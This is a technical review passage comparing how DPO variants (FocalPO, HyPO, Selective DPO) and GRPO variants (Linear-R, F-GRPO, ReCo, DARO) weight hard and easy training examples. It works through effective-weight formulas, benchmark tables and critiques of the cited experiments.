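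Chen and colleagues prove that the trained model ranks a pair correctly by likelihood exactly when $m \ge \beta c$, where $c = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$ is positive when the reference model favours the rejected response. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 50$, a gap that two long responses can easily have. The margin then has to reach 5 ($p = 0.993$) for the ranking to become correct, but by that point the pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.007, so DPO has almost stopped training on it.

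Two years later, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, described the same mechanism and called it premature satisfaction. They measured how often it can occur on UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI-labelled comparisons. Even the best of their three reference models favoured the rejected response in about 45% of pairs. Their remedy, HyPO, treats the reference model as neutral on those pairs and leaves DPO unchanged on the rest. For example, with $\beta = 1$, if the reference model favours the rejected response by 3 and the trained model still favours it by 1, DPO's margin is 2 and the weight is 0.12. Under HyPO, the margin is −1 and the weight is 0.73. On two AI-judged chat benchmarks, HyPO's scores were on average 41% higher than DPO's in relative terms.

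HyPO and FocalPO mostly act on different pairs, although this result looks like the opposite of FocalPO's reduced weight on misranked pairs. HyPO gives more weight to pairs that the model has started to learn but still ranks wrongly by likelihood, while FocalPO gives less weight to pairs on which the model has moved in the wrong direction since training began. FocalPO would barely change the weight of the pair in the example, which has $p = 0.88$ under DPO.

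It is also unclear how many of the uncorrected pairs DPO should correct. If 60% of raters prefer one response, the ideal margin is $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a perfectly trained model would still assign the preferred response a lower likelihood whenever $c$ exceeds about 4. Length also affects the ranking, because total probability falls as a response gets longer. On one set of comparisons, four preference-tuned models ranked 40% to 42% of pairs correctly by total likelihood and 53% to 54% by likelihood per token. Better ranking does not guarantee better text, either. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

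### FocalPO

Liu and colleagues first wrote FocalPO's factor as $(1-p)^{-\gamma}$, but this often made the gradient numerically undefined, so they replaced the factor with $p^\gamma$ as an approximation. Both factors increase with $p$, but the original raises the loss on easy pairs, while the replacement lowers it on hard ones. At $p = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, the original raises the loss by 26%, while the replacement leaves it almost unchanged.

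The FocalPO experiments fixed $\gamma$ at 0.05 and used two models. Mistral-Base 7B was trained on UltraFeedback pairs judged by GPT-4, and Llama-3-Instruct 8B on pairs of its own responses judged by ArmoRM. The main benchmark was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with reference answers. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. Arena-Hard works similarly with 500 harder prompts. The strongest competing method was SimPO, a DPO variant that drops the reference model, scores responses by likelihood per token and requires a minimum margin between the two responses' scores.

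| Model and measure (win rates, %) | DPO | SimPO | FocalPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B, AlpacaEval length-controlled | 48.2 | 53.7 | 54.7 |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B, AlpacaEval raw | 47.5 | 47.5 | 49.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B, Arena-Hard | 33.1 | 33.8 | 34.6 |
| Mistral-Base 7B, AlpacaEval length-controlled | 20.6 | 21.5 | 22.5 |
| Mistral-Base 7B, AlpacaEval raw | 18.6 | 21.4 | 20.1 |
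| Mistral-Base 7B, Arena-Hard | 16.4 | 17.0 | 17.1 |

FocalPO beat DPO on every win-rate measure, but SimPO had a higher raw win rate than FocalPO on Mistral. The only large gain was 6.5 points in length-controlled win rate on Llama. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of almost 2 points if each comparison is a plain win or loss, so most of the other differences could be noise. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, FocalPO scored lower than DPO with Llama (72.6% vs. 75.4%) but higher with Mistral (33.0% vs. 31.8%).

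To see which pairs FocalPO favours, one has to differentiate the whole loss, including the new factor. The effective weight becomes

$$w(p) = (1-p)\,p^\gamma\,(1 + \gamma \log p).$$

An ordinary focal factor gives $(1-p)^\gamma\,[(1-p) - \gamma\, p \log p]$. The table compares both with DPO, using the exponents that Liu and colleagues chose.

| $p$ | Margin | DPO | FocalPO, $\gamma = 0.05$ | Ordinary focal factor, $\gamma = 1$ |
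| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.466 | 0.423 |
| 0.1 | −2.2 | 0.900 | 0.710 | 1.017 |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.990 | 0.605 | 1.026 |
| 0.001 | −6.9 | 0.999 | 0.463 | 1.005 |

With $\gamma = 0.05$, FocalPO's weight peaks at $p \approx 0.096$, a margin of about −2.2, where the model gives the recorded preference less than a one-in-ten chance. A pair there gets about 1.5 times the weight of a pair with zero margin and seven times the weight of a pair with $p = 0.9$. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' description of the weight as a bell-shaped curve that is highest for margins close to zero. They also say that it shifts the focus to pairs the model already ranks correctly, but those pairs gain no weight relative to DPO. Their share of the total weight rises only because the total is smaller. FocalPO with this $\gamma$ is better described as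 DPO with less weight on badly misranked pairs.

On Mistral, even that effect was probably slight. With $\beta = 0.01$, a margin of −2.2 requires the log-probability gap between the two responses to move by more than 200 in the wrong direction, and few pairs are likely to move that far in a single pass through the data. For $p$ between 0.4 and 0.8, FocalPO's weight is 91% to 98% of DPO's, so the benchmark differences are hard to attribute with confidence to the reweighting.

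The other half of the argument for FocalPO is that ordinary focal weighting did worse than plain DPO. Liu and colleagues used the same learning rate for both focal variants, but set the exponent $\gamma$ to 1 for the ordinary factor and 0.05 for FocalPO. Under DPO, a pair with $p = 0.1$ has 9 times the weight of a pair with $p = 0.9$. FocalPO lowers this ratio to 7, and the ordinary factor raises it to 52. The experiment therefore compares a slight tilt towards easy pairs with a strong tilt towards hard ones. An ordinary factor with $\gamma = 0.05$ would have raised the ratio only to about 10, and nobody has shown that this would hurt. Setting both exponents to 1 would not have been a fair test either, because FocalPO's weight is then negative for $p$ below 0.37, and training would lower $p$ further for those pairs.

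An independent comparison found no clear benefit from FocalPO. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B with 20 versions of DPO, including FocalPO, on preference pairs built from the model's own answers to GSM8K problems. Li ran each version five times and scored it by the share of exactly correct answers. After correction for multiple comparisons, no variant was significantly better than plain DPO, which averaged 49.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. A small benefit could easily have gone undetected, since even a variant 4.1 points ahead of DPO did not reach significance. Rankings also changed with scale. SimPO was far worse than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters but better at 7 billion, so a result for FocalPO on a small mathematics model is weak evidence about chat models of the size that Liu and colleagues used.

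### Dropping the hardest pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) went further in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* and gave the hardest pairs no weight, whereas some curricula keep small-margin pairs but leave them until a late stage. Their method, Selective DPO, needs a difficulty score before the main run begins. They first defined a pair's learned step as the point in training after which its margin stays above 0.4, measured only on pairs held out from training. This takes a lot of compute because the model must be evaluated after every update.

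The DPO loss on held-out pairs is a substitute that takes less compute. Selective DPO splits the dataset in half at random, trains one model on each half, and scores every pair with the model that did not train on it. It does this three times and averages the scores. Scoring therefore requires six training runs on half the data, about as much training as three full passes. The main run then uses only the easiest pairs, ordered from easy to hard.

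Difficulty in this sense was stable. Gao and colleagues measured the learned steps of 300 test pairs in 40 runs, covering four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters with ten training subsets each, and the pairs were learned in much the same order across runs. Within each model, the average learned step and the average held-out loss had a rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.93. The score therefore captures something real about a pair, but it is unclear from these results what that is. Mislabelled pairs would also come out as consistently hard, because a wrong label is wrong in every run.

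Training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback gave much larger gains than FocalPO did, from weaker starting points.

| Model and measure (win rates, %) | DPO | SimPO | Selective DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval length-controlled | 15.1 | 21.5 | 27.1 |
| Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval raw | 12.5 | 20.8 | 28.9 |
| Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | 10.4 | 16.6 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3 8B, AlpacaEval length-controlled | 18.2 | 22.0 | 24.9 |
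| Llama-3 8B, AlpacaEval raw | 15.5 | 20.3 | 25.3 |
| Llama-3 8B, Arena-Hard | 15.9 | 23.4 | 24.1 |

The AlpacaEval figures probably overstate the advantage of Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues chose the 50% cut-off after looking at results on the same 805 instructions, though with a different judge. Models trained with Selective DPO also tend to produce longer responses, and on Gemma-2 9B and Qwen-2.5 7B their length-controlled win rates were only comparable to those of competing methods. There is stronger evidence for the basic finding that leaving out hard pairs helps, which held across all four models and both datasets, with a tuned learning rate for plain DPO. The easy pairs worked about equally well in sorted and random order, so the gain came from leaving out the hard ones.

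The exclusion lowered mathematics scores. Mistral's GSM8K score was 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues suggest that this happened because mathematics problems are common among the dropped pairs, and because the trained model often gave correct answers in a conversational style that the benchmark's strict format rejects. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. The other three models scored between 1 and 6 points lower with Selective DPO than with DPO.

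In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) recommended the opposite, using almost the same measure of difficulty. They scored each pair by its margin under a separate model already trained on preferences, and kept the 10% with the smallest margins. They ranked by signed value, so pairs that the scoring model got wrong came first. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on four datasets, one with human preferences and three with synthetic ones. Training on the selected 10% beat training on the full dataset in seven of eight AlpacaEval comparisons. Length-controlled win rate was unchanged at 18.4% on UltraFeedback and rose by up to 2.4 points on the other three datasets.

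A random tenth also did well in their experiment, and on one dataset it beat the full data by 1.5 points. The amount of data evidently mattered little there, so the fairer comparison is between hard pairs and random ones, and the hard pairs did better by about 1 point of length-controlled win rate. When Qi and colleagues trained reward models on the selected pairs, the full dataset gave better overall accuracy on three of the four datasets. On one of them, accuracy on reasoning questions was 61% with the selected pairs and 84% with all of them.

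Qi and colleagues also included Selective DPO as a baseline, and it was no better than random selection on length-controlled win rate for any of the datasets. This is weaker evidence against Selective DPO than it seems, because all methods used 10% of the data, whereas Gao and colleagues used 50% and warn that keeping too few pairs restricts training to trivial ones. Qi and colleagues also describe the baseline as relying partly on a reward model's uncertainty, which is not how Selective DPO chooses pairs. The disagreement remains open, because the two groups used different scoring models, starting models and amounts of data.

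### Wrong labels, near ties and pairs beyond the model

A low $p$ may be due to a wrong label, a near tie, or a real difference that the model cannot yet recognise. These explanations lead to different predictions, which experiments can check.

| Explanation | Reversing the label | Training a larger model | Asking more raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong label | Helps | The model rejects the label more firmly | Most contradict the label |
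| Near tie | Makes little difference | The model stays close to 50% | They split |
| Beyond the model's capacity | Hurts | The model learns the pair | Most confirm the label |

Gao and colleagues favour the third explanation and tried to rule out the first. They reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a small, carefully cleaned dataset, and performance still dropped when training reached those pairs. They concluded that wrong labels are not the main cause, but the test doesn't show this. If a quarter of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would leave three quarters wrong. The result rules out only the possibility that most of the hardest pairs were mislabelled.

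In a second test, they reversed only the labels that ArmoRM judged to be wrong. This raised DPO's length-controlled win rate by 0.3 points on Mistral and 0.9 on Llama, whereas dropping the hardest half had raised it by 12.0 and 6.7. If ArmoRM finds most of the errors, wrong labels explain only a small part of the gain. Neither test addresses the second explanation, because reversing labels does nothing for near ties.

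The main evidence for the capacity explanation comes from Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes. Gao and colleagues added pairs from easy to hard and got the best results with the easiest 64% of pairs for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion. They ran each size ten times and found the best share by fitting a parabola to the scores. Wrong labels or near ties would not easily explain why larger models benefited from harder pairs. But larger models may also tolerate bad labels better, and the experiment did not separate this tolerance from a greater capacity to learn hard pairs.

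Examples from the same dataset suggest a mixture of causes. Near the 60% mark of the difficulty ranking, where performance began to decline, Gao and colleagues inspected three pairs. All three had correct labels but called for long addition, logical inference or translation from Japanese into Filipino. At the top of the ranking, they judged two of three preferred responses to be mislabelled. One prompt asked whether a sentence followed from a text and offered three possible answers, and the label favoured a long, excited reply about World Cup tickets over a plain "Yes." Three pairs at each level are far too few for an estimate, but they are consistent with capacity mattering in the middle of the ranking and bad labels at the top.

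A model can also end up with a wrong ranking because it isn't flexible enough to fit every comparison. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which a model with one parameter chooses among three responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. When 50 of the 60 comparisons were between the first and third responses, DPO gave the best response a probability of 0.21, the lowest of the three. With 10 comparisons of each pair, the best response got 0.48. Which pairs such a model misranks depends partly on how often each kind of comparison occurs, and it can misrank rarely compared pairs even when their labels are correct.

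Independent evidence suggests that UltraFeedback, the dataset that gave Selective DPO its largest gains, has poor labels. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) notes that GPT-4 often gave identical scores to the preferred and rejected responses, and that people agreed with its judgements only 59% to 68% of the time. DPO produced better Llama and Qwen models on almost all benchmarks after the researchers removed pairs whose labelled order disagreed with a separate reward model's scores. This supports the first two explanations, although a reward model can also misrank a correctly labelled pair that is too hard for it. The filter probably removes rather different pairs from those that Selective DPO removes, since Gao and colleagues found that reward-model scores for easy, medium and difficult pairs overlapped heavily.

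In simulations, the experimenter knows which labels are wrong. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) introduces a method that keeps full weight on comparisons where the model's ranking matches the label and corrects only the others. With 20% or 30% of labels reversed, it estimated the true preferences more accurately than DPO and the other methods tested. With no reversed labels, it was only slightly less accurate than DPO, with an error of 0.178 against 0.162, while two methods that always assume some labels are wrong had errors of 0.311 and 0.445. A mismatch between the model's ranking and the label is therefore a usable sign of error when errors are common and preferences are otherwise learnable. The simulations do not show how often mismatches in real data come from labeling errors.

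For a model of fixed size, all three explanations give some reason to reduce the weight of the hardest pairs, which may be why papers report gains from both cruder and subtler versions of the idea. What the model loses when a pair is dropped depends on which explanation applies. It loses nothing if the pair is mislabelled and little if the pair is a near tie, but dropping a correctly labelled mathematics pair removes a skill from the training data. The most direct way to tell the explanations apart would be to collect several human judgements for each of the hardest pairs. Most public datasets do not allow this check because, as Chen and colleagues point out, they either use a single rater or publish only the combined verdict.

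## Weighting prompts by success rate

The case for giving hard items more weight is stronger when a program checks answers against a reliable answer key than it is for preference pairs, because wrong labels are less of a concern. Heckel and colleagues raise the weight of hard prompts and train even on groups in which every rollout fails. F-GRPO lowers the weight of easy prompts, and DARO learns a separate weight for each difficulty level. The experiments on all three methods used 0/1 rewards from an automatic check.

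### Linear-R and related weights

Linear-R, the simplest of the weights that Heckel and colleagues propose, divides the advantage by the group's success rate:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \hat p}{\hat p}$$

Every wrong rollout then has an advantage of −1, and every correct one has $(1-\hat p)/\hat p$. If one rollout in eight is correct, its advantage is +7, compared with +2.65 under GRPO. The effective weight is $1-p$, which falls linearly from the hardest prompts to the easiest. When all rollouts fail, the formula divides zero by zero. Linear-R sets the advantage to −1 in this case, matching wrong rollouts at every other success rate, so groups with no correct rollouts now contribute to the update.

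Sqrt-R has an effective weight of $\sqrt{1-p}$ and also gives an advantage of −1 to every rollout in an all-failed group. Plateau-R has a constant effective weight of 1/2 for prompts with $p$ below 1/2 and uses GRPO's weight for the rest. It gives an advantage of −1/2 to every rollout in an all-failed group.

The argument for these weights comes from a simplified model of training on a single prompt. Let $\omega(p)$ be the weight on the gradient of the success rate, so that the effective weight is $p(1-p)\,\omega(p)$. With unlimited rollouts, and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ that limits each update, the success rate grows as

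$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,p(1-p)\,\omega(p).$$

A larger $\omega$ always makes this faster, so Heckel and colleagues fix the total $\int \omega\,dp$ and look for the shape that reaches a target success rate soonest. If time means the number of updates, the best shape is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is GRPO's weight. But a model with success rate $p$ takes $1/p$ rollouts on average to produce one correct answer. If each moment of training therefore counts as $1/p$ instead of 1, the best shape is $1/(p\sqrt{1-p})$, which is Sqrt-R. For small $p$, this is almost the same as Linear-R's $1/p$.

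By their formulas, going from $p = 0.03$ to perfect success takes Sqrt-R 23% more updates than GRPO but 25% fewer rollouts. Starting from $p = 0.5$, it takes only 1% fewer rollouts. The theory therefore predicts a benefit mainly for models that start out failing almost everything. It does not cover the −1 rule, because it assumes unlimited rollouts, in which case no group ever fails completely.

The experiments fit this prediction. In the TinyZero setup, the base model Qwen2.5-3B learns to solve arithmetic puzzles through reinforcement learning alone, with 16 rollouts per prompt. From an initial test success rate of 0.025, GRPO, RLOO and Uniform-R reached about 0.74, while Linear-R, Sqrt-R and Plateau-R reached about 0.80. All six improved together for the first 150 to 200 steps. After that, only the three methods with asymmetric weights kept improving, though many prompts still had low success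 rates. Three separate runs of Linear-R gave similar results. Uniform-R also gives hard prompts a large weight but stopped improving, which suggests that easy prompts have to lose weight as well.

The choice of weighting made no clear difference for models that had already learned to reason from worked examples. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 0.38 to between 0.53 and 0.56 on MATH with every weighting. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from about 0.3 to 0.5 on a harder mathematics set, and no weighting did clearly better than the others. By step 90 of the MATH run, hardly any prompts had a low but nonzero success rate, so a weighting that favours such prompts had few to emphasise.

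### When every rollout fails

Groups in which every rollout fails are common. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports that with 16 rollouts per prompt, they made up nearly 45% of groups early in training and about 35% at the end. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 across checkpoints between the share of prompts with all-failed groups and model performance. This is weak evidence that training on these groups would help, because a better model fails less often anyway.

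What an all-failed group can teach follows from the fact that the probabilities of all responses add up to 1. Let $g_+$ be the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over all the correct responses the model could give, and $g_-$ the average over all the wrong ones, each weighted by the model's own probabilities. Then $p\,g_+ + (1-p)\,g_- = 0$, which gives

$$-g_- = \frac{p}{1-p}\,g_+.$$

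Moving away from wrong responses therefore moves the model towards correct ones on average, but only slightly if correct ones are rare. At $p = 0.01$, the average update from a wrong response is about 1% as large as the update from a correct one, and at $p = 0$ it is zero. The update from any single group is much larger than this average, but most of it is noise that depends on which wrong responses the model happened to sample. Lowering the probability of eight wrong answers spreads that probability over all other responses, most of which are also wrong on a hard prompt.

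The model therefore learns nothing about the answer to an unsolvable prompt, such as a question with missing information. Such a prompt wastes computation under GRPO, F-GRPO and DARO but leaves the model unchanged, while under Linear-R it adds noise every time it comes up. Heckel and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained the base model Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, where it initially solved 1.3% of problems. All-failed groups dominated the gradient for Linear-R and Plateau-R, so the researchers set the advantages of those groups to zero for the first 50 or 100 steps. With this warm-up, Plateau-R did slightly better than GRPO.

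On TinyZero, however, the all-failed groups were useful. When Heckel and colleagues set the advantages of these groups to zero throughout a Plateau-R run, training became less stable and the final result was worse, though still better than GRPO's. A smaller step size restored stability but not performance. The formula above implies that with 16 rollouts, all-failed groups supply only about 6% of the average update on a very hard prompt, so their benefit probably comes from something other than their share of that update.

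A comparison with rejection sampling, which trains only on correct rollouts, supports the same conclusion. Leaving aside clipping and the reuse of rollouts, its average update equals Linear-R's, because a constant −1 applied to every rollout adds nothing to the average update. Yet rejection sampling did much worse than Linear-R on TinyZero, and worse than GRPO. Penalising failures evidently has a benefit beyond its effect on the average update, perhaps because it keeps the model's responses varied. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise found that models trained only on wrong responses could reach comparable reasoning performance.

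A uniform penalty is the same for a near miss and a hopeless attempt. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a group of eight failures on a programming problem. Four rollouts used up their 8,192 tokens without ever running code, and a fifth ran out after one failed attempt to run code. The other three ran code until they reached the limit of eight turns, but they had built their program on a wrong idea. A uniform penalty could discourage running out of tokens if that habit recurs across many prompts and successful rollouts elsewhere avoid it, but it could not provide the right idea for this program.

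Several methods vary the penalty. *NGRPO* (2025) adds an imaginary rollout with the maximum reward before computing the advantages. In an all-failed group of eight, every real rollout then has an advantage of −1/3, a milder version of Linear-R's rule. *Don't Waste Mistakes* adjusts the penalty according to the model's confidence in each wrong answer. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) ranks the failures and sets their advantages by rank. Any such ranking has to use information beyond the 0/1 reward, and the method's quality depends on the quality of that information. The paper also found that hard prompts often stay unsolved for many steps and then abruptly become solvable, so a long run of failures is poor evidence that a prompt is unsolvable.

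### F-GRPO and the loss of rare correct answers

Reinforcement learning often makes a model's typical answer more accurate while reducing the range of problems it can solve given many attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. In *F-GRPO*'s experiments, GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's average pass@1 on six mathematics benchmarks from 10.9% to 37.3% but lowered its pass@256 from 70.5% to 64.1%.

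*F-GRPO* attributes part of this loss to the size of the group. Suppose a prompt has success rate $p$, and some of the correct responses, with total probability $\tau$, use an unusual method. An update misses them if none of the $N$ rollouts uses that method and the group still has mixed rewards. The probability of missing the unusual method is $(1-\tau)^N$, from which one subtracts the cases where all the rollouts are correct or all are wrong:

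$$(1-\tau)^N - (p-\tau)^N - (1-p)^N$$

For $p = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.05$, the probability that the model learns from a group with no example of the rare method is 45% with two rollouts, peaks at 72% with five, and falls to 66% with eight and 19% with 32. Very small groups often provide no training signal, and large ones usually contain an example of the rare method.

Such an update raises the probability of the correct answers in the group, and some of the increase can come from correct answers outside it. *F-GRPO* illustrates this with a simulated model that chooses among 128,000 answers, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of correct answers rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a small share of them.

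F-GRPO can't observe which correct answers are missing from a group, so it uses the success rate $X/N$ as a rough guide and multiplies every advantage in the group by the focal factor $(1 - X/N)^\gamma$. Groups with many correct rollouts, where the model needs the least reinforcement, lose the most weight. The factor does not make rare answers more likely to appear, so updates on the example prompt miss them as often as before. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and half the rollouts correct, however, those updates are only 71% as large.

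The effective weight becomes

$$(1-p)^\gamma\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

which peaks at $p = 1/(2+2\gamma)$, or 1/3 for $\gamma = 0.5$ and 1/4 for $\gamma = 1$. Small groups further reduce the already small weight of the hardest prompts. With eight rollouts, a prompt with $p = 0.01$ produces a mixed group only 8% of the time. When it does, usually with one correct rollout, the weight for $\gamma = 1$ is 0.29, slightly below GRPO's 0.33.

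The main experiments used eight rollouts and added the factor to GRPO, DAPO without its dynamic sampling, and CISPO, a GRPO variant with a different clipping rule. These are the mathematics averages for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Algorithm | pass@1 (%), without → with focal factor | pass@256 (%), without → with focal factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 37.3 → 38.6 | 64.1 → 70.3 |
| DAPO | 39.4 → 40.5 | 69.3 → 72.5 |
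| CISPO | 39.5 → 39.5 | 73.2 → 76.8 |

Two other models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, showed the same pattern. Pass@256 on mathematics rose by 0.3 to 8.1 points in all nine combinations of model and algorithm, and pass@1 never fell. On science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following, pass@256 rose by 4.1 points on average. For GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, the gain in mathematics mostly restored what training had removed, since the untrained model's pass@256 was already 70.5%. Outside mathematics, the trained model's pass@256 remained below the untrained model's (63.3% against 70.7%).

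The pass@1 figures slightly overstate the gain in accuracy. For each combination, the researchers tried $\gamma$ values of 0.5, 1 and 2 and reported one of them, while the baseline had no equivalent setting to tune. With GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, pass@1 fell from 38.6% at $\gamma = 0.5$ to 37.2% at 1 and 36.1% at 2, and the last two were below plain GRPO. Pass@256 hardly changed. The gain in coverage is therefore more robust than the gain in accuracy, and larger exponents often trade accuracy for coverage.

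A focal factor also shrinks the gradient, and smaller steps alone might preserve the range of the model's outputs. To test this, *F-GRPO* includes a run of plain GRPO with the learning rate cut by 32%, the average reduction that $\gamma = 0.5$ would cause if success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1. This run reached 37.8% on pass@1 and 69.2% on pass@256. The lower learning rate alone achieved 5.1 of the 6.2 points that F-GRPO gained on pass@256 in mathematics, but only 2.0 of 7.4 points on the other benchmarks. The comparison is inexact because real success rates are not evenly spread and the AdamW optimiser largely cancels any constant change in gradient size. Still, this model can get most of the mathematics gain without weighting prompts by difficulty.

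Two other simple changes gave higher coverage than F-GRPO but lower pass@1. Adding a KL penalty to GRPO gave a pass@256 of 72.0%, and differential smoothing, which modifies the rewards, gave 73.8%. Plain GRPO with 32 rollouts per prompt did about as well as F-GRPO on both measures, but it required four times as much sampling.

In the maze experiment, a network with about 3 million parameters learned to find its way through mazes, each with a single path that counted as correct. Depending on the group size, final pass@1 was 65.6–75.8% with GRPO and 74.4–93.6% with F-GRPO at $\gamma = 0.5$. Pass@256 was 67.3–76.9% with GRPO and 75.9–96.5% with F-GRPO. Preserving rare correct answers can't explain these gains, because each maze has only one correct answer and the formula for missed answers gives zero. The benefit must come from moving weight between prompts, for example from mazes the network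 already solves to those it doesn't.

There is also some direct evidence that rare correct answers survived better in the language models. *F-GRPO* examines 97 prompts and, for each, takes the five correct responses that were least likely under the original model. After training with eight rollouts, the combined probability of these five responses was higher under F-GRPO than under GRPO for 89 of the 97 prompts. Both effects may therefore contribute.

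### ReCo

Weighting the responses within a group protects rare answers more directly than weighting the prompt. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCo*, point out that high-probability responses appear more often among the rollouts and so collect more total gradient. They weight each response by $1/(G\bar\pi)$, where $G$ is the group size and $\bar\pi$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. They also replace the ratio GRPO uses to scale each token's update with one that gives less weight to tokens that have become near certain and more to those where alternatives are still plausible.

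Training used MATH problems and rewarded correct answers. ReCo raised average pass@64 on five mathematics benchmarks from GRPO's 65.8% to 68.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and from 69.0% to 72.6% for the 7-billion-parameter version. The largest gain over GRPO was for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 46.2% to 57.5%, but this was still below the model's score of 59.7% before this training. The two methods had about the same pass@$k$ for small $k$. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, using only the response weight gave a pass@64 of 68.1%, and using only the token ratio gave 67.7%.

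The response weight varies much less than the argument for it suggests. If two 500-token responses have average token probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, one is hundreds of billions of times more likely than the other, but their weights differ by only 6%. As written, the formula also makes every weight small. With eight rollouts and an average token probability of 0.9, the weight is about 0.14, which shrinks the reward part of the update to about a seventh while leaving the KL penalty at full strength. Since a KL penalty improved pass@256 in the *F-GRPO* experiments, some of ReCo's gain may come from the relatively stronger KL penalty. A GRPO run with a stronger KL penalty would help to separate this effect from that of the weighting itself.

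### DARO

Zhou and colleagues object to any fixed formula, because the best weights may change as the model learns. Their method, DARO, sorts the prompts in a batch by success rate. Eight rollouts give seven levels, from 1/8 to 7/8, once the silent groups are gone. Each level has its own loss $\mathcal{L}_p$ and its own weight $w_p$, and training minimises

$$\sum_p \big(w_p\,\mathcal{L}_p - \ln w_p\big)$$

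over the model's parameters and the weights together. Without the logarithm, training could shrink a positive loss simply by lowering its weight to zero. With it, the best weight satisfies $\mathcal{L}_p - 1/w_p = 0$, so $w_p = 1/\mathcal{L}_p$ and every level contributes $w_p\,\mathcal{L}_p = 1$. A level with a loss of 0.10 gets a weight of 10, and one with a loss of 0.02 gets a weight of 50, whichever of them is harder. DARO thus equalises the levels and has no built-in preference for hard prompts.

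However, the GRPO loss can be low even when the model does poorly. Before the model has changed, each rollout contributes the negative of its advantage times its length. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so if all responses have the same length, the loss is zero at every success rate. Otherwise, it is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ times the difference between the average lengths of wrong and correct responses. Zhou and colleagues also derive an approximation that depends on $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and on response lengths.

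Dividing by this loss cancels GRPO's $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so DARO's ideal effective weight depends mainly on how much longer wrong answers are than correct ones. If this gap is the same at every level, all levels have equal effective weight, as under Uniform-R. A level with a larger gap gets less weight. If correct answers are longer, the loss is negative and no best weight exists.

In practice, the weights may not have come close to these values. AdamW rarely moves a parameter by much more than its learning rate in one update. With a learning rate of 0.001 and 600 updates (two in each of 300 training steps), a weight could change by only about 0.6 in total.

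The gains were modest. Zhou and colleagues trained three models on mathematics problems and averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO (%) | DAPO (%) | DARO (%) | Benchmarks where DARO scored below GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.7 | 20.3 | 21.4 | AIME 2024 (1.0 vs. 2.1), AIME 2025 (0.0 vs. 0.2) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 39.6 | 40.1 | 40.6 | AIME 2025 (5.7 vs. 7.3), Minerva (29.8 vs. 31.3) |
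| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 48.4 | 50.8 | MATH-500 (81.8 vs. 84.0) |

DAPO is a fairer baseline for DARO than GRPO is, because DARO and DAPO both generate extra prompts and discard the silent groups. DARO outperformed DAPO by 1.1, 0.5 and 2.4 points. *F-GRPO* also includes a run of DARO on Qwen2.5-7B. Its pass@1 was 37.3%, the same as plain GRPO's, and its pass@256 was 69.4%, about the same as that of GRPO with a lower learning rate.

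### The three designs side by side

The effective weights for a group of eight are as follows. The DARO row assumes equal length gaps and fully adapted weights, and only the ratios between its entries matter.

| Method | 1 of 8 correct | 4 of 8 correct | 7 of 8 correct | All 8 wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | No update |
| Linear-R | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.13 | Advantage of −1 for each rollout |
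| F-GRPO, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.12 | No update |
| F-GRPO, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.04 | No update |
| DARO | 1 | 1 | 1 | No update |

Linear-R and F-GRPO with $\gamma = 1$ both give a hard prompt with $p = 1/8$ seven times the weight of one with $p = 7/8$. But Linear-R gives the hard prompt 1.75 times the weight of a prompt with $p = 1/2$, while F-GRPO gives it only 1.16 times. A higher learning rate can't make up this difference, because it scales all three weights equally.

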